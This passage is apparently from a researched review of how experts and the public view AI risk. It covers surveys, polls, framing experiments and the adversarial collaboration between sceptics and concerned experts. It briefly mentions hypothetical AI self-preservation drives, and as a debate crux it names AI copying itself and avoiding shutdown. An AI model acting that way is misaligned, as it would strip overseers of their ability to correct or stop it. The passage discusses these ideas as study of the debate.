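Field also asked for reactions to nine statements. Respondents who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that AI systems will develop self-preservation drives and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

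These clusters of opinion don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Those who did may think the danger is real but smaller than the most prominent warnings suggest.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains disagreement

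Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. Of the experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

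A handful of safety researchers account for part of the link. Their average scores on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Their average on the off-switch statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. About 25 people in the survey knew scalable oversight well. If all seven safety researchers were among them, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed from 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%.

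The remaining gap has two plausible explanations. Reading about scalable oversight may convince people that an off switch is not enough, or people who already doubt the off switch may be more likely to read about scalable oversight, as in Trammell's account of who stays to hear an argument. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between them.

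Other results from Field's survey suggest that ignorance is not the whole explanation. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed anyone's answers, and some participants who read one gave reasons for rejecting it. One disagreed with the premise that extending a line on a graph gives a reliable forecast, because the same method applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors too small for physics to allow.

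A better test would follow new doctoral students for several years, recording their views and their reading from before they encounter the safety literature. Students' views should shift after they read it if reading changes minds, but if selection is responsible, the students who later read it should already be more worried than their classmates at the start.

Familiarity with AI has a mixed relationship with worry among the public too. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 29% of frequent users expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. Using a chatbot every day may make future systems seem more powerful, which is a reason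 for both hope and fear.

### What worries AI researchers most

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "our survey suggests not".

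The AI Impacts survey, which also questioned AI researchers, seems to contradict this. Field reports that roughly 40% of its respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

Both results could be true of the same people. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe and is certain that criminals will use it for fraud next year. She may well answer "fraud" when asked what worries her most, but she will answer 15% when asked for the probability of catastrophe. She would then be among the 97% who didn't mention existential risk in one survey and the worried 40% in the other.

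Each question also has its own bias. Answers to an open question reflect whatever comes to mind first, which may be this week's news. A request for a probability asks people about a catastrophe they may never have considered, and a person with no real opinion can still type "10". The AI Impacts figure also covers catastrophic outcomes in general, not only extinction.

Existential risk ranked low in London partly because of how the team divided the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, "advanced AI" had 2.0% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true total is probably lower, since one answer could fall into several categories. Merging categories also raises the total for use-related concerns, because Karanam found that nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse,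 overuse or uncritical use. Those concerns would still rank first, but existential risk would be in the top ten.

The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) included both kinds of question. About 40% of the 273 students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet when the students described their biggest concerns in their own words, only nine answers were about extinction. Some of the difference may come from students who skipped the open question, but both questions went to the same group, so it can't come from surveying different groups, as it could in the surveys of researchers.

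The results differ again when experts choose from a fixed list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top concern was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance. The five-year limit also gave experts who expect a catastrophe in the 2040s a reason to pick other risks.

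### Experts and the public on the same questions

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to AI experts in the United States and to the American public. They found that the public was more worried about AI than the experts were.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
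| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

For the public half of the study, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 people in August 2024. The public was far more worried than the average expert, so it can't simply have adopted the typical expert view. People may have listened to an alarmed minority of experts, or they may be judging from their own jobs and experience of technology companies. People who expect good things from AI are more likely to make a career of it, so the experts' optimism isn't neutral evidence either.

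These questions are about AI in general. A respondent who fears for her job and one who fears extinction would both answer "more concerned than excited", so the comparison doesn't show whether experts and the public disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

The public's answers have changed little since. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI. But young adults have become as wary as their elders. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

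### How wording changes the answer

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI differ widely across five polls. YouGov produced two, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a third, which YouGov ran for Yahoo News, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a fourth, which the research firm Public First ran for Politico. The fifth is Quinnipiac University's September poll, whose dates and sample come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. The table shortens the questions.

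| Poll | Dates | Adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 | Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? (Up to three.) | 16% picked AI |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
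| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The two YouGov surveys in the first rows are the clearest comparison, but they don't show that fear of AI fell by two-thirds between 2023 and 2025. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were still concerned about AI ending the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and Yahoo's 53% figure came two months after the 16% figure.

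The results differ mainly because the 2025 question limited respondents to three dangers. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%) were all chosen more often than AI, and someone who chose those three could not also choose AI, however much it worried them. The 2023 question had no such limit. It also measured concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so people could be very concerned about an outcome they considered very unlikely.

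So campaigners can accurately say that nearly half of Americans are concerned about extinction from AI, while sceptics can cite the one in six who rank AI among the most likely causes of extinction. Small percentages call for particular caution, because 3% of respondents in the 2025 survey chose a zombie apocalypse.

Wording can even change which party looks more worried. In an August 2025 survey that gave people three choices for likely causes of human extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But 56% of Democrats, compared with 12% of Republicans, had used one of their choices on climate change, leaving fewer for AI. When YouGov asked in March 2026 how concerned people were that *a technology* would end the human race, with no limit on the number of worries, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, according to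 *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

### Present harms

Far more people accept arguments about present harms than about human extinction. In that March 2026 survey, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% were concerned about the end of the human race.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 how AI would affect various parts of life over ten years. Sixty-nine per cent expected a negative effect on privacy, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of news. Democrats and Republicans were closer on privacy (74% and 65%) than on the environment (58% and 37%). The age gap on the environment was wider than the party gap, with 67% of people under 30 expecting harm and 35% of people over 64.

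People were more positive about AI in medical research. In an earlier round of the survey, 57% expected it to help and 16% expected it to do harm.

Annenberg asked about 13 areas, but not about bias or discrimination. These are central concerns of the AI ethics community, so the survey can't show whether that community's best-known argument has reached the public. Even AI researchers mentioned bias in only 4.5% of their answers to the University College London survey.

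Quinnipiac asked respondents which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. A third of the public is still a large audience for the argument about loss of control.

### Before and after 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and polls later that month produced some of the highest figures yet. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after that date to show whether the warnings caused those figures.

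In Quinnipiac's late September poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Three weeks of alarming news apparently had almost no effect on this answer. But the question is about daily life, and someone can become more afraid of extinction while still expecting AI to help with everyday tasks like homework.

YouGov's long-term comparison of concern about extinction from AI starts in 2023 and shows a rise among liberals but not among conservatives. That rise could have happened at any point in the three years. But YouGov's headlines from September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggest that concern about AI has increased recently in both the United States and Britain.

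Annenberg can best measure the effect because it interviews mostly the same people each time. Between its two rounds in 2026, both before September, the share expecting AI to harm the United States barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey can detect a change. If Annenberg interviews the same people again, it could identify who became more worried after September and what they had believed before.

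### Party, sex and country

Two polls from the same month differ on whether Americans' views of AI divide by party. CBS News, which interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, reported that views weren't closely tied to age or party. The Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious".

In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In total, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk of this. They differed more over what to do, with 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanting a pause in development. Politics seems to affect how seriously people rate the danger and what they want done about it more than whether they see any danger at all.

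Differences between men and women also depend on the question. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 16% of men and 17% of women picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. But 34% of men felt positive about AI in general, compared with 16% of women. Men were also more likely to say they understood the issues surrounding AI (68% against 44%). The survey didn't test understanding, so part of that gap may be a difference in confidence.

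Public First asked Politico's questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France as well as the United States. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45% and 51% wanted a pause. Americans differed mainly in how certain they were, with 17% thinking destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. All six are wealthy Western democracies, so the results are not evidence of opinion in China or India.

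### Trust in the people who talk about AI

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all and another 29% did not have much. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. When CBS News asked in June 2026 why companies were encouraging people to use AI, large majorities said the motives included gaining power and replacing human workers.

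The public has little more confidence in the government. Two-thirds of respondents to the June CBS poll doubted that government policies would ensure appropriate use of AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in Fox News polls, 39% of voters in 2023 and 36% in 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that experts and the public both dislike all the options for who should govern AI.

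All of these questions are about whether companies will behave well and whether governments can control them. The answers don't show whether people believe what companies say, since a person might trust a company's engineers to describe a fault accurately but not trust its managers to fix it. The polls also don't measure whether people believe what scientists or journalists tell them about AI, although most arguments about AI reach the public through one or the other.

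Low trust in executives hasn't stopped the public from worrying. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% held both views. Some of them may distrust everything executives say, including their warnings, and worry for other reasons. Others may worry because people they distrust are in charge of a powerful technology.

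### Which argument, and from whom

Poll answers rarely show which argument a respondent has heard, or from whom. Open questions get closer to people's reasons. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 to describe AI's risks to society in their own words. Researchers could go further and ask people for the best reason they have heard for thinking that humans might lose control of AI, the best reason for doubting it, and where they heard each. They could then compare the answers with the premises in the original arguments, as Koçak and colleagues did with podcast guests. Answers about where people heard a reason would be the least reliable, since many people remember a claim long after forgetting who made it.

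## Experiments on what people do with an AI risk argument

In an experiment, unlike a survey, the researcher supplies the argument, chooses at random who receives it, and compares their answers with those of people who didn't. Several of the studies below lack the random choice or the comparison group, which limits what we can conclude from them. The largest study has both, and it tests the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

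### The distraction claim

The claim became prominent in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That June, a *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that policy should rest on sound research, and that too much AI research comes from companies or company-funded academics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords said policymakers must not let exaggerated fears of extinction distract them from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

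Critics who make the distraction claim may have any of these losses in mind:

- *Public attention*: people who hear about extinction stop worrying about the systems already in use.
- *Research money*: funders pay for work on hypothetical machines instead of documented harms.
- *Policy time*: legislators and officials spend their limited hours on future systems.

Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. For example, voters may keep worrying about biased hiring software while the committee that could regulate it spends its session on superintelligence.

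Most critics made the claim in editorials, blog posts and interviews, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as an argument with explicit premises. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Their first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
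2. Technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually downplayed the dangers. Their evidence on the third effect is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive calling biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", but one apology doesn't show what companies usually talk about.

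They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that thinking about a very large danger can lead people to consider smaller ones on the way to it. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a person concerned about present harms may want companies to remove bias from their training data, which a person concerned about extinction may consider ineffective.

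Even if none of the four effects is real, the claim could still be true simply because a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days. Researchers would have to measure how much one topic displaces another, because philosophical analysis can't establish it.

### Whether warnings of extinction reduce other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such narratives draw public attention away from those harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

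Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read only about existential risk, another only about immediate harms such as bias, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, or how significant they would be. Participants in the June study rated all three.

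The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. Its last column gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

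| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are rises, but only one is clearly more than chance. The one fall, of 0.42 points in the second study, came very close to the usual 5% threshold. The adjustment for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would pass an unadjusted threshold by chance alone. The fall did not reappear when they repeated the question in the third study. That study's result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point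 scale unlikely.

So reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people take present harms much less seriously. But participants rated each danger separately and could give both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, so the ratings don't measure whether the two compete for limited attention. A more direct test of distraction would give participants ten minutes with a set of articles about AI and record which ones they opened.

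The result is evidence against the claim that discussing long-term AI risks distracts individuals from present ones, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further than the experiments support by declaring the distraction claim untrue.

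### Research money and policy time

The evidence on money and policy is observational, and most of it is from 2023 and 2024. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organisations kept receiving money after warnings of extinction became common. For example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced they would give over $200 million to efforts focused on present harms.

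These sums make an immediate collapse in funding implausible, but they don't show what the organisations would have received otherwise. A foundation that supports ethics research may never have considered paying for work on existential risk, in which case the two weren't competing for its money. Studying a fixed budget that has to cover both, such as a government research programme, would be more informative.

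Both sides can find examples in policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. At the Bletchley Park summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution.

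They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. However, critics say that catastrophic risk uses up legislators' time, and legislators had already spent time on the vetoed bill. Counting the hearing days and staff assigned to each subject would test that claim better than counting the laws that passed.

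### A short argument, with and without objections

The distraction experiments show how a warning affects other worries, but not whether an *argument* for existential risk persuades anyone. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 attempt to test this with about 570 Americans across four polls. Participants gave the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave the probability again. The researchers call the project "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful error checking.

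In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. One argument was that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI, as a new and more able "species", would dominate humans. One objection on AI Impacts' list is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Of the 40 people in this poll, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same.

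AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their probability estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points.

The result with counterarguments is hard to attribute to chance. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 attempts. The rise without counterarguments is less certain. Roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison between the two results is also imperfect, because the counterarguments appeared in separate polls, without random assignment.

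The way people entered their answers made a big difference. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose a range by pressing a button gave much lower initial probabilities, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. A change of 1.3 points is small by comparison.

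The control argument is another reason for doubt. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising probabilities, though, so the answers weren't pure noise. But only about 45 people read each argument, and a handful of them could have changed either ranking.

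For the same reason, the comparison between serious arguments is only suggestive. Arguments that ordinary human activity could get out of hand, for example because AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies, raised probabilities most. Arguments about AI as a hostile new agent came next.

The argument from expert opinion came last, though campaigners use it often. Participants read that the typical expert often gives extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of between 0.4% and 5%, but their own median estimate was already 11%. A reader of the results suggested that participants had moved towards the experts' estimate. If so, they responded sensibly, and a campaigner who quotes a 5% risk to alarm an audience may reassure anyone who had guessed higher.

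AI Impacts has links to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on existential risk, and critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to its focus on that subject. But these results mostly make the arguments look weak, which a bias in their favor would not explain.

Objections may weaken an argument less when someone answers them. At the Harvard event described earlier, Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that of 89 people who answered both questionnaires, 29 raised their estimate of existential risk and 6 lowered it. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. But the study had no control group, the comparison leaves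 out about half of the 180 attendees, and Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves. Researchers could separate the effect of replies from the effect of a persuasive speaker by giving people the same written objections with or without replies.

### Nearer harms as campaign messages

If arguments about extinction move people so little, campaigners may do better with another subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and write as campaigners who want the public to demand regulation.

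An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

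This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it measures only which messages they prefer to others, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages made people more likely to write to their representatives. The test also didn't record whether anyone took action, and the most popular theme may not produce the most letters. In focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

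Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could also change the theme's score a lot. A line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about average.

Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They didn't check any of these explanations in their message test. The first fits rather badly with the results, because weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but did better than inequality.

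Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, the test made people choose between messages. They chose messages about existential risk less often than messages about nearer harms, which is further evidence that existential risk doesn't easily displace those harms in the public's mind.

The paper's advice has a drawback for anyone who wants the argument about loss of control to spread. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children does not learn that argument from it, even if the organisers have it in mind. She may also be satisfied with a law that protects children but does nothing about loss of control.

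### Eight weeks of disagreement

Most people in the surveys had probably given AI risk little thought. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited people with strong, opposing views, after an earlier forecasting tournament exposed large disagreements between experts and forecasters. In April and May 2023 it ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarized it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024).

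Each side had 11 participants. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The two groups spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls.

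| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

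The gap between the groups' estimates narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants didn't credit the project's arguments for their change of mind.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. But a reader of their summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires a long chain of events will multiply the probabilities of the steps and get a small chance of catastrophe, while someone who thinks survival requires a long chain of successes will get a small chance of survival in the same way. Each may follow the other's reasoning and still disagree about which outcome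 needs many things to happen.

The sceptics and the concerned group roughly agreed on when AI would become very capable. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people at everything, how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived.

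The two sides nearly agree about the next thousand years partly because that question covers a much wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. Their near-agreement also depends on putting most of the danger in later centuries. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, that would imply about a 2.7% chance of such harm by 2100, more than twenty times their forecast of an existential catastrophe.

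The groups also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether the auditor METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. Yet one of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. They mostly wanted answers to different questions, with the concerned group more interested in progress on alignment and the sceptics in lethal technologies.

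Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presenting it as a test of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Results in other fields are also mixed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said such a project had changed their beliefs or their opponents', 24% described no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A project can therefore be useful even if it doesn't bring the two sides' probability estimates much closer.

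The 22 participants are too few and too unusual to represent everyone who argues about AI. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so most had presumably already heard the main arguments. At Harvard too, people who knew little about the subject changed their views much more than those who knew a lot. Both results fit the idea that an argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it.

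One of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. A respected colleague's change of view might therefore persuade them more than another month of debate with an opponent.

### The same argument from different speakers

To learn how much the speaker matters, an experimenter has to keep the argument the same and change only who appears to make it. Some experiments on subjects other than AI risk nearly do this. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that offered evidence tailored to their beliefs. The dialogues reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

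In debates with GPT-4, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its view, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. But these beliefs weren't assigned at random, so some participants may have decided they were talking to an AI because they agreed with it.

Neither experiment varied the speaker's motives, which people usually suspect in disputes about AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes a design that researchers could adapt. Before talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, some participants saw a general warning, some saw the warning and an account of that AI's specific motives, and some saw neither.

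Researchers could attribute the same passage about losing control of AI at random to an AI company's executive, an ethics professor or an engineer with nothing to gain. Half of the readers would also get evidence they could check for themselves. If people discount speakers as the calculation in the section on formal models describes, who the speaker is should matter much less to readers who have checked the evidence. The researchers would also need to ask readers whether they think fear of AI helps or harms the executive's company.

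### Paid readers and single sittings

Most participants in these studies answered in the same session as they read the message. Hoes and Gilardi used five headlines, and AI Impacts used one short argument. An effect measured so soon may disappear within a week, and a message that has no effect after one reading may have one after months of repetition. The results therefore can't rule out that years of news about extinction slowly reduce or increase concern about present harms.

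Another problem is that participants were paid, and paid participants read what the researcher gives them. Hoes and Gilardi recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Trippenbach and colleagues used commercial survey panels. At home, someone who clicks on a story about extinction may skip the one about biased hiring software, which is how distraction would work if it happened.

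A news app could run a more realistic experiment by showing stories about existential risk more prominently to some readers than to others, chosen at random. It could record what they read over the next several months, then ask about their views of both kinds of harm. This would be harder now than in 2024 because, after the news of September 2026, much of any control group would already have seen warnings of extinction.

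## Accusations of bad motive and the record of money and disclosure

Researchers can tell participants in an experiment what a speaker stands to gain, but listeners in the public dispute over AI have to guess. Each side suggests unflattering motives for the other. Readers can check some of these claims against published records of who paid whom, though fewer than the accusers tend to assume.

### The pause letter and the reply

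In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). The signatories warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. They cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI posed profound risks.

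Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, did not welcome the citation. In a joint reply at the end of the month, they supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the real harms came from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and answer for their products.

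Most of that reply is argument that readers can assess. They can find out whether companies exploit the workers who label their data, and consider whether a six-month pause would help those workers. But Bender and her colleagues also said the signatories worried about the wrong things because of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They called it a dangerous ideology. This explanation may fit some signatories well, but it fits others badly, such as Gary Marcus, who had spent years criticising exaggerated claims about language models. Even if longtermism explains why someone holds a belief, that doesn't show whether the belief is true.

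The letter's defenders were also open to accusations of bad motive. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he registered xAI, a new AI company that would have gained from a pause by its rivals. That is a fair reason to doubt Musk's sincerity, but not that of the other 30,000 signatories.

### Advertising and regulatory capture

Critics of AI companies often say that warnings about AI are advertisements for it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, gives a careful version of this accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic are considering stock-market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars. Investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. Serazio, a professor of communication, doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He thinks a warning can be true and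 also help sales, and he calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

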